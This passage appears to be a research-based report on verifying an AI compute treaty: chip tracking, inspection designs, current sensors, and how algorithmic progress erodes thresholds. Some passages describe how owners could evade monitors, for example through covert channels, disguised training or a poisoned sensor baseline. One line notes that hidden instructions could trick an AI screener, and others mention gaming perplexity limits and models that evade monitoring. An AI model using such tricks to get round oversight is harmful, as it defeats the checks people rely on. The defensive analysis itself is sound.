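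Location verification could replace many of these visits. A trusted computer at a known address sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is no more than 200 kilometers away. A chip in Shanghai could not pass this test if the computer were in Singapore, almost 4,000 kilometers away, because the chip's owner can only slow the reply, not speed it up. The reply needs a secure digital signature, or another chip could answer instead.

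The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to researchers cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not to distinguish a registered data center from a secret one across town. If someone disconnects a chip, monitors would know that it had stopped replying, but would still have to find it.

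On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in AI must run its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The software uses server data and signal delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, and it already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia will also send staff to inspect sites, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia has not said when the software requirement will begin.

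Physical visits by the seller do not guarantee that chips stay out of China. One smuggler's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia staff inspected the equipment to check that it was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly diverted to China.

Chip companies have disagreed about whether tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called a tracking bill "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia's technical staff privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, though its November announcement makes Foster's account easier to believe.

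Nvidia's objection to remote shutdown is more serious. It argued that a "kill switch" would give hackers a way into the chip, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Location checks don't require a kill switch, because the chip only has to answer a message.

The proposed Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. Faisal reports that on December 3, 2026, it cleared the last obstacle to being added to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The defense bill would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. None of the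 three had become law by December 4.

### Would a treaty do better?

In several ways, the export controls have been a harder test of chip tracking than a treaty would be. The Chinese government did not agree to them, and Epoch AI notes that selling smuggled chips is legal in China, so a smuggler only has to get the chips across the border. If China had signed a treaty, its police and customs officers could pursue the sellers, and foreign inspectors could visit the buyers.

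A treaty would also make violations easier to prove. Advanced chips are legal in most countries today, so investigators who find 50,000 missing from a company's sites must still show that the chips went to China. Under a worldwide registry, the owner would have to account for them wherever they were. Sellers would still have a reason to ignore signs of smuggling, since they earn money on every chip, but they could lawfully sell to fewer customers without an inspector knowing.

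However, a treaty banning dangerous training has to meet a much stricter standard. Epoch AI estimates that the smuggled chips amounted to about 3 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and roughly a third of China's. Export controls that leak this much may still slow China down, which is their purpose, but the same leak could defeat a ban. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are 3 percent, the world had about 22 million. To ensure that fewer than 10,000 were hidden, inspectors would have to account for all but one in 2,200.

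Some of the evidence that exposed the smugglers would also be missing if a government secretly broke a treaty. Reporters could interview gray-market sellers because the sellers wanted customers, but a government could buy chips through a few trusted agents and would have no reason to advertise. We can therefore learn more from export controls about catching traders than about catching a state project.

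The hardest chips to track would be those that have already changed hands. MIRI's draft treaty calls for counting old chips as well as new ones, but smugglers have left false names and labels in the sales records that inspectors would need. The Chinese government could probably find many of these chips if it wanted to, since their owners have little reason to fear Chinese law. An amnesty for chips declared by a certain date might bring in more. Foreign inspectors would then have to judge whether the declaration was complete, using an independent estimate that ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million chips.

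## Can inspectors tell what declared chips are being used for?

Even after governments have registered every chip in a data center, inspectors have to find out whether the chips are running models or training them, since the same chips can do both. The owner could prove which by showing inspectors its files, but these contain its models, its customers' conversations and perhaps military secrets. No government would let a rival's inspectors see them.

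Engineers are therefore designing systems that would let inspectors check a narrow claim, such as whether the chips ran only approved models, while revealing almost nothing else.

### A design for two governments that distrust each other

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes such a system in detail. This working draft from MIRI's technical governance team assumes that the chips' owner wants to cheat undetected, that the inspectors want to steal secrets, and that each side has a hostile government behind it. The system works in five steps.

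1. Record the traffic. Technicians divide the data center into groups of perhaps a few hundred chips. On every cable that connects a group to the outside, they install a simple device called a network tap. Everything that enters or leaves passes through it, including users' questions and the model's answers.

2. Commit to the record. The tap converts each batch of traffic into a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint. Changing one letter of the traffic would change the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the traffic from the hash. Inspectors receive only the hashes. The owner keeps the traffic and a list of which hashes belong to which job, and can't alter the traffic later without creating a mismatch.

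3. Choose samples at random. Inspectors pick some of the hashes, perhaps months later, and the owner must produce the matching traffic. An owner who can't do so fails the check.

4. Re-run the work. The traffic goes to a small, isolated group of computers inside the data center. They run the declared model on the recorded question and compare the result with the recorded answer. If the owner secretly used a different model, the answers should differ.

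5. Release a verdict. The computers check whether the model is on the approved list and whether the job was permitted. They report only that the job passed, or which hashes need investigation.

In 2025, the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues proposed a similar "digital perimeter" around a data center. Cankaya's draft focuses on who would build the equipment. Rival governments are unlikely to trust the same complicated chip, because a manufacturer can sabotage such a chip in ways that are nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

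The design therefore uses at least three computers for the re-running, including one that the owner trusts, one that the inspectors trust and one that a third party supplies. Nothing leaves the room unless their results match. The owner can also check the network taps. A glass splitter sends the owner a copy of each tap's output, so the owner can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap is sending nothing else. Both sides can examine the splitter under a microscope.

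Re-running a job exactly is hard because chips round numbers as they add them, so adding in a different order can change the last digits and eventually a word in the answer. If inspectors tolerate small differences, the owner can hide information in them. Cankaya has shown on a model with 4 billion parameters that a computer can reproduce the original arithmetic if the owner logs details such as the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chip processed together. The program is a proof of concept and is not yet efficient.

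### How many jobs would inspectors have to check?

If a fraction p of the jobs is banned and inspectors check n jobs at random, their chance of catching at least one banned job is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1 percent of a data center's jobs are banned and inspectors check 300 jobs at random, the chance that they include at least one banned job is about 95 percent. That chance is nearly the same whether the data center ran a million jobs that day or a billion.

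| Jobs checked | Chance of a catch if 1% are banned | Chance of a catch if 0.1% are banned |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% |

Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 chips. If the owner devoted 0.1 percent of the fleet's work to banned training, and all jobs were the same size, the training would occupy 200 chips. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they would need about two months to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Inspectors who checked 300 jobs a day would have a 95 percent chance of catching the owner within ten days.

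"Zero-knowledge" proofs could eventually replace the re-running. These mathematical proofs let an owner show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described such methods as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. In November, Anthropic and its academic partners released FlashProve, which they tested on a model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) that FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much computing as ordinary inference.

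Proving every request would be far too expensive, but inspectors need only a sample. With FlashProve, one H100 can process about 110 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so it could prove 300 requests of 1,024 tokens each in about 47 minutes. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI. However, the developers can't yet promise that their paper, formal proofs and software all match, and a proof about one answer doesn't show what else the chips were doing.

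### Work that never enters the record

The sampling arithmetic is valid only if every job is in the record. A cheating owner would try to keep banned jobs out of the record so that inspectors couldn't sample them.

Taps on a data center's outside cables are meant to stop the results of secret training from getting out unnoticed, not to prevent the training itself, as Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. An owner might hide data in the timing of messages or in rarely used parts of their address labels, so the proposed device sends messages on at new times and overwrites those parts with random numbers. The owner might also use a hidden radio or send signals through the power lines. In an overview, Cankaya suggests guards, filters and jamming, and considers it much more practical to keep such leaks below a few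 thousand bits a second than to eliminate them.

Whether that is enough depends on what the owner wants to smuggle out. At 1,000 bits a second, a 100-gigabyte model would take about 25 years to send. But developers often adapt a model by training a small add-on, and a 100-megabyte add-on would take nine days. The owner could also leave a secretly trained model inside and send out its answers at about 20 words a second, which would be too slow for a business but fast enough for a few researchers or generals.

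Inspectors therefore also need evidence that the chips had no spare capacity. They could fill a machine's memory with random data and ask for pieces of it at short notice, which would show that no hidden model was taking up the space. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of chips and hours for its disks.

Inspectors could also compare the declared work with the most work the chips could have done. The comparison would have to be very precise. If inspectors could not tell whether the declared work had used 95 percent of the chips' capacity or all of it, an owner with 200,000 chips could hide the work of 10,000, enough for a training run far above the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

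### Measuring the electric current

A sensor on the power supply might detect hidden work without access to the owner's data. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Software learned the patterns of the declared work, which was answering requests and sitting idle, and flagged anything else.

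The software had been given no examples of training, but it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained some, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. On the test day, the chip secretly switched between inference and training 188 times, and the software detected every episode, typically within three seconds. Earlier systems had learned from examples of training and did worse against unfamiliar disguises. Kimpson reports that one system's detection rate fell to 43 percent.

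The weakness is that somebody must first record the permitted work on the owner's chips. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the roughly 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, the monitor completely stopped detecting one kind of hidden training. Inspectors got no sign of the problem, and a simple test would not have exposed it because the monitor still detected undisguised training.

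The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips before acting. The experiment used a single chip and a small model of 168 million parameters, and nobody tried to adapt the disguises to the detector. The results are encouraging for a first test, but they do not show that the method would work in a large data center whose owner is determined to evade it.

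### Simpler limits, and changes to the chips

Switching chips off is by far the easiest restriction to check. MIRI's draft treaty requires it wherever inspectors cannot get enough assurance about how chips are being used. Scher and colleagues propose that on-site inspectors confirm the chips stay off, and an electricity meter would also help. But the owner loses all lawful use of the chips.

The draft also allows limits on the speed of the connections between chips. When chips train a 70-billion-parameter model together, one full set of the updates they exchange is about 140 gigabytes, at two bytes per parameter. A 1,000-token answer is about 0.2 megabytes, even with the 200 bytes of packaging per token that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues assume. A slow connection could therefore carry the answers but greatly delay training, and inspectors would not have to read any of the data.

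The new methods for training across distant sites exchange less data, so they would weaken this restriction too. The limits also have to allow fast connections within each group of chips, because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. A group of 300 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days without any outside connection, but it would need more than ten years to reach 10^26. Speed limits on connections therefore work much better for enforcing a ban on the largest training runs than for enforcing a threshold as low as MIRI's.

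Manufacturers could instead build the monitoring into the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a second processor that sits beside the AI chip in a sealed case. It would count the chip's operations, keep records that inspectors could verify, and destroy its secret keys if anyone opened the case. It might even certify that a chip had not run a prohibited computation, which inspectors would need to enforce a ban.

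Baker and colleagues think features inside chips could eventually leave the smallest margin for error. But they also see severe security problems, including suppliers that one side does not trust, and warn that owners may have to replace insecure chips. The Chinese government would have little reason to trust an American chip that reported on its owner, and the American government would have little reason to trust a Chinese one. Cankaya advises researchers to give shared trusted chips a very low priority. New hardware takes years to reach data centers, while taps and sensors could be added to the chips already there.

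### Training that looks like ordinary use

All these methods work best when training and inference are clearly different. The difference is much less clear in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take most of the computing.

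A cheating owner could use monitored chips to have an approved model produce millions of attempts, then send the text to a hidden site for the training adjustments. Every job would pass the re-running test because the approved model did write the text. If, hypothetically, producing the attempts took 90 percent of the computing, the hidden site would need only a tenth of the chips.

A list of approved models would make this trick less effective. Normally, the improved model makes the next round of attempts. If monitored chips could run only approved models, the attempts would come from an increasingly outdated model, and the new model would learn less from them. But developers also train models on text written by other models, and an approved model could still write that text.

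Inspectors could look for suspicious patterns, such as thousands of attempts at one problem. But companies have lawful reasons to do this too, such as testing a model or choosing the best of many answers. So inspectors would have to judge the purpose of the work, which requires more access to its content than checking which model did it. Cankaya asks how much hidden reinforcement learning would matter, but leaves the question open.

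The difficulty also depends on what the agreement allows. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes checking that chips only run permitted models from checking that training stays within agreed limits. Checking for permitted models could support a complete pause on training. Checking training limits is probably harder, but it would let some training continue. One reason it may be harder, according to Cankaya's overview, is that to monitor training, technicians must put a whole cluster inside one perimeter or tap the extremely fast connections between its chips.

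*AI 2040* proposes starting with inference alone and adding verified training later. Lui does not object to work on inference but warns against relying almost entirely on it. MIRI's treaty allows smaller training runs with approval, so it would also need checks on training.

### Better checks can expose more secrets

To re-run a job, the isolated computers need the model, the customer's question and the answer. One of those computers belongs to the inspectors, so the owner must make sure it leaks nothing. Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter. A rigged computer could leak one bit at a time by producing results that don't match the others, and 256 mismatches would be enough to reveal a 256-bit encryption key. The two sides would therefore have to agree on how many mismatches to tolerate.

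They would also need a way to investigate the failures. A mismatch might come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. Inspectors who see only "pass" or "fail" can't tell which, and an innocent owner may have good reasons not to show them more. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree in advance on increasing levels of disclosure, but leaves the details to them.

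Nuclear arms control offers a partial precedent. A warhead's radiation can reveal its design, so engineers built systems that analyze the measurements in isolation and show inspectors only whether the warhead passes. Those systems performed one fixed test, whereas an AI agreement might require software to read conversations and decide whether someone was designing a weapon. An AI model could read them and return a one-word verdict, but an owner might be able to get a false verdict by hiding instructions in the text.

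Military data centers are the hardest case. Excluding them from inspection would protect their secrets but give a government an obvious place for banned training. Including them would be risky even if inspectors saw only hashes, because a sudden rise in the number of hashes could show that a military operation was under way.

Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips used for months. This would protect the privacy of smaller owners but leave out the smallest runs that MIRI wants to ban. They also worry that whoever controls the monitoring could abuse it, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

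### What engineers have built so far

Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that chip owners could probably circumvent the technical methods until researchers made substantial progress. Engineers have since built and tested several of the parts.

| Method | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Switching chips off | Needs no new technology |
| Re-running sampled work | Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot on a rack of H200s |
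| Network taps that neither side has to trust | Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues have published a design |
| Current sensors | Kimpson has tested one on a single chip |
| Proofs of inference | FlashProve works on a large model |
| Filling and checking memory | Amodo has run early experiments |
| Monitoring features inside chips | Basic security features are common, but designs that rivals could both trust are not ready |

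The missing network tap may not take long to build. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a little for parts. Cankaya wants the complete system to be deployable within weeks or months and to cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent. Nobody can check whether the system meets these goals until its parts work together.

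The most useful evidence may come from people trying to defeat the equipment. Lucid Computing, a startup, is running a test site with racks of H100 servers. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. None of these projects has yet shown the whole process, from the taps to the conclusion about how the chips were used, working in a commercial data center against a skilled opponent.

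A government that wanted to halt training now would therefore need cruder methods. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects that a pause today would probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let the owners turn their chips back on.

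## What would monitoring of computing power miss?

Even if inspectors found every chip and knew what each one was doing, they could not work out how capable each AI model was. They could work out how much computing went into it, but capability also depends on methods and data.

### How fast a threshold erodes

Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that let developers reach the same capability with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of its speed. Based on hundreds of models, it found that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about 2.8-fold a year between 2012 and 2023.

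If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, it will fall 1,000-fold in about six years. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 10^26 FLOP, so at that rate a developer could match them with 10^23 FLOP by about 2031. MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep 16 H100s without inspection, and those chips could do that much computation in about ten weeks.

Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but not for long. Over the same six years, the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to 10^21, which a single H100 chip can perform in 12 days.

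Newer estimates are lower. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate at about 2.1-fold a year for the same period. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better methods reduced it 3.7-fold. If those gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

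| Fall in the compute needed | Time for a 1,000-fold fall |
|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 6 years |
| 2.1-fold a year (Gundlach and colleagues) | 9 years |
| 1.9-fold a year (Patel and Han) | 11 years |
| Threefold every three years | 19 years |

None of these estimates covers 2026, when progress seems to have accelerated. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures on how badly its models predict text. Since early 2026 the error has been falling about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs probably explain part of this. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. If so, the jump would be little help in predicting how fast a threshold will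 erode from now on.

### New methods from a handful of chips

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a limit on chips might also slow algorithmic progress. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, MIRI researcher Barnett (2025) investigated how many chips they need. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in earlier versions of those models. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train all the models for the original paper and noted the speed of the hardware.

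About half of the innovations needed no more computing power than eight H100s provide, and about two thirds needed less than 16, the number the treaty would leave uninspected. About two thirds also used less than 10^22 FLOP in total, the level at which the treaty's monitoring begins.

The transformer is the most famous example of a method that such monitoring would miss. Its inventors used one machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Barnett estimates that all their experiments took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 11 hours on an H100. Developing other methods requires many chips, but only briefly. For example, the experiments for ZeRO, a technique for dividing training among chips, used hardware as fast as 50 H100s but required a negligible number of operations.

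Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the data leave out anything that companies kept secret, as well as later tests of whether a method still worked in larger models. They also leave out failed experiments, which may have used much more compute than successful ones.

Experiments are also getting bigger. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, total compute grew about 2.5-fold a year. If these trends continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would require about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, and a strict limit would block many innovations. But researchers may have run larger experiments simply because they had more chips, and a ban would give them good reason to use less compute.

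### Do the gains depend on scale?

A method invented on a few chips may not help much when it is used on only a few chips. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues removed recent innovations from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the innovations they tested, including the transformer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. Including published estimates for innovations they did not test, the total reduction since 2012 was about 76-fold, far below the 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues had estimated. A 76-fold gain over 11 years is about 1.5-fold a year, close to the slowest case in the table.

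They argue that most of the remaining gain appears only in larger training runs. When they compared transformers with the design that transformers replaced, the transformers' advantage grew with the size of the run. By extrapolating, they estimated that the advantage was about 350-fold for a large 2023 run.

This is a long extrapolation, because their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters. Ho and colleagues had looked for the same effect in historical data and found it negligible. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that some methods work better at large scale, but guesses that this slows progress at AI companies only slightly.

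If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a limit on compute is more valuable than simple estimates of its erosion suggest. Researchers restricted to small runs would struggle to tell which of their ideas were important, and would gain less from the good ones.

Even so, the "large" run in their calculation was 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s could complete in about nine days. Anyone with that many chips could already get most of the gains they describe. The treaty's limit would mainly block future methods that help only in runs above 10^24 FLOP. Even those methods might be discovered with very little compute, as the transformer was, though it benefits greatly from scale.

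### Finished models and open releases

A computing-power threshold for training runs works best if a model gets most of its ability from one very large run. This run, called pretraining, teaches the model to predict text. Developers then improve the model through post-training, which includes reinforcement learning.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to work done after pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Barnett notes that post-training has usually needed much less compute than pretraining, although developers are spending more on it. Someone who starts with a finished model can therefore skip the stage that has usually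 needed the most compute.

Some developers let anyone download their finished models. One such model, DeepSeek-R1, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Sixteen H100s would have needed almost eight years to do that training, but they can run or modify a downloaded copy right away. A government can forbid new releases, but it can't recall copies people have already saved. Anyone who broke a ban could therefore start from the best model released before it.

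A violator could also steal a model that its developer had kept private. Scher, who examined how governments might verify limits on research, recommends better security and rules against releasing models that can do AI research, but doubts that companies could keep out a powerful state's hackers. Inspectors could restrict monitored chips to approved models, but a violator could still run a stolen model on hidden chips, and running a model takes relatively few chips.

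### Checking what researchers do

To close these gaps, MIRI's draft treaty adds limits on research. Scher's June 2026 paper lists 28 ways to check whether people are obeying those limits, but leaves open exactly which research to ban. This is hard to decide because a method that makes a model cheaper to run may also make a better model cheaper to train.

One proposal is to place full-time auditors inside the companies most able to break the rules. Since 1978, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant. In an AI company, auditors would check that staff were running existing models for customers and not developing better ones. An AI system could screen the company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. But the auditors would need proof that the system had screened all the code and that nobody had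 tricked it.

The second approach is to watch people. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and for intelligence agencies to notice if a group disappeared into a secret project. Governments could also pay informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

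As a third check, the treaty would require developers to submit the code for training runs above 10^22 FLOP, and inspectors would compare it with a list of approved methods. An unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had been doing forbidden research. A secret project could still invent a method on a few hidden chips, but it could not test the method on a large monitored cluster without risking detection. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, that is a serious obstacle.

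Inspectors could also test the models. If nobody is using more compute or better methods, new models should not be much more capable than old ones, so an unexplained improvement would be a reason to investigate.

Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, to a tenth of the threefold rate, a 1,000-fold fall in the compute needed would take about 63 years instead of six. Progress would probably slow less than that, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas. The tools for achieving even part of this slowdown include interviews, searches and employee-monitoring software, all of which a government could misuse.

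### When AI does the research

Most of these checks assume that people do the research. Today a secret project needs both experts and chips, but once AI can do the experts' work, the project will need only chips. Anyone with a copy of a sufficiently capable model could then run many AI researchers at once. A project with few human employees would have few potential whistleblowers, and watching several thousand well-known scientists would no longer reveal much.

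Automated AI research is easier to monitor in one respect, because people have fewer legal and moral objections to intensive monitoring of software than of human beings. On declared chips, classifiers could read everything an AI system wrote and flag forbidden research, though users might disguise the work. Scher considers hidden data centers the hardest problem, because they could run both the automated researchers and their experiments.

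AI companies had not fully automated their research by late 2026, but they had made substantial progress toward it. The evaluation group METR investigated Anthropic's progress in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) infers that AI labor has roughly doubled the speed of progress so far, without a shortage of compute holding it back. If that meant thresholds eroded twice as fast, a 1,000-fold fall would take about three years.

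*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's page of short posts, offers another explanation for the speedup. It points out that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have been the cause. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. It suggests that both companies sped up when they adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic did so later.

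A shortage of chips might also eventually restrain automated research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough training compute to use them. In that case, even a sudden leap in algorithms could raise capability only so far until the developer got more chips. A ban on large training runs would then work well even if AI systems were doing the research. Davidson thinks such bottlenecks may still appear, but sees only slight evidence either way in METR's findings.

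### Limiting capability instead of compute

If compute is an unreliable guide to capability, governments could try to measure capability more directly. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. Researchers usually report its logarithm, also known as pretraining loss:

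log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score 0, and a model that always gave the right token a 50 percent chance would score 0.69.

Pachocki expects major new capabilities to appear at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Under the proposed limits, developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

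OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, adopted the idea on November 30. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, using perplexity as a shared measure, and prove they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they did not say what the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

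A limit on a model's score has the great advantage of remaining effective when pretraining methods improve. A developer who finds a way to reach the permitted score with a thousandth of the compute is still not allowed to exceed it.

On December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's scores, but argued that the measure was an inadequate basis for a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 (Ifeng Tech), summarizes three objections.

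Pretraining loss (or perplexity) doesn't reflect what a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, against 149 for o3. A minimum permitted loss set between their losses would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

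Kaplan also argues that developers could easily game the measure with changes to training that make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. The third objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

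*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A model that never predicted the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones. Scores are also hard to compare even when nobody games them. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which makes each token easier to predict and lowers the score per token. This problem seems solvable, and Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could build a common test fairly easily.

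They are more worried that, while companies waited, researchers could build up a stock of better methods without using them. If someone stole those methods, or a company broke the agreement, capabilities could jump almost to where they would have been without the limit. They also think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's models into superhuman AI researchers. They still support the proposal because it would gain some time and create a standard that companies could improve, but they would prefer to limit algorithmic progress as well.

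Kaplan would add three measures: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic has started publishing figures on the third, and in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* it promises to let outside evaluators check such figures. These measures would cover much of what a count of chips leaves out. However, evaluators can test a model only if they have access to it, so the measures would help supervise known companies but not find a secret project.

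## How far could a hidden project get, and how long could a ban last?

Even the people who design these agreements expect them to miss some chips. How much that matters depends on how many chips are missed and how long their owners can work undisturbed.

### How many chips would escape?

A MIRI researcher guesses that inspectors under a well-run treaty would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, but says that nobody knows the real number. A government might, for example, hide chips before the treaty began, or gather ordinary chips and adapt them for AI.

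In a more detailed estimate for its Plan A, the AI Futures Project assumes that the Chinese government starts diverting chips a year before the agreement, and that both China and the United States act competently. It estimates that China could then hide 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent interval) without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before counting the chance that inspectors find some of them later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives a similar figure, with 1.5 percent of existing chips hidden.

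Much of the difference between the two estimates may come from when the agreement starts. In the Plan A scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so 1.5 million is about 0.75 percent of the total. The same share of the roughly 22 million that existed at the end of 2025 would be 165,000, which is well inside the MIRI researcher's range.

Both estimates could be too low. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers have already moved about 3 percent of the world's AI compute past American export controls. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could name the companies that owned 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Some of the rest belong to known smaller companies, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Inspectors with access to sales records should be able to find many of these, but they would have to find nearly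 all of them to reach the low end of MIRI's range.

### What could those chips train?

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed, and a training run might use 40 percent of that. In a year, one chip would therefore contribute:

10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP

The table multiplies this by the number of hidden chips. It also shows how long they would take to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty, and to match Grok 3. That model was the largest known in mid-2025, at about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*

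| Hidden H100-equivalents | Compute in one year | Time to reach the treaty limit | Time to match Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 3 days | 3 years |
| 500,000 | 6 × 10^27 FLOP | 83 minutes | 23 days |
| 1.5 million | 2 × 10^28 FLOP | 28 minutes | 8 days |

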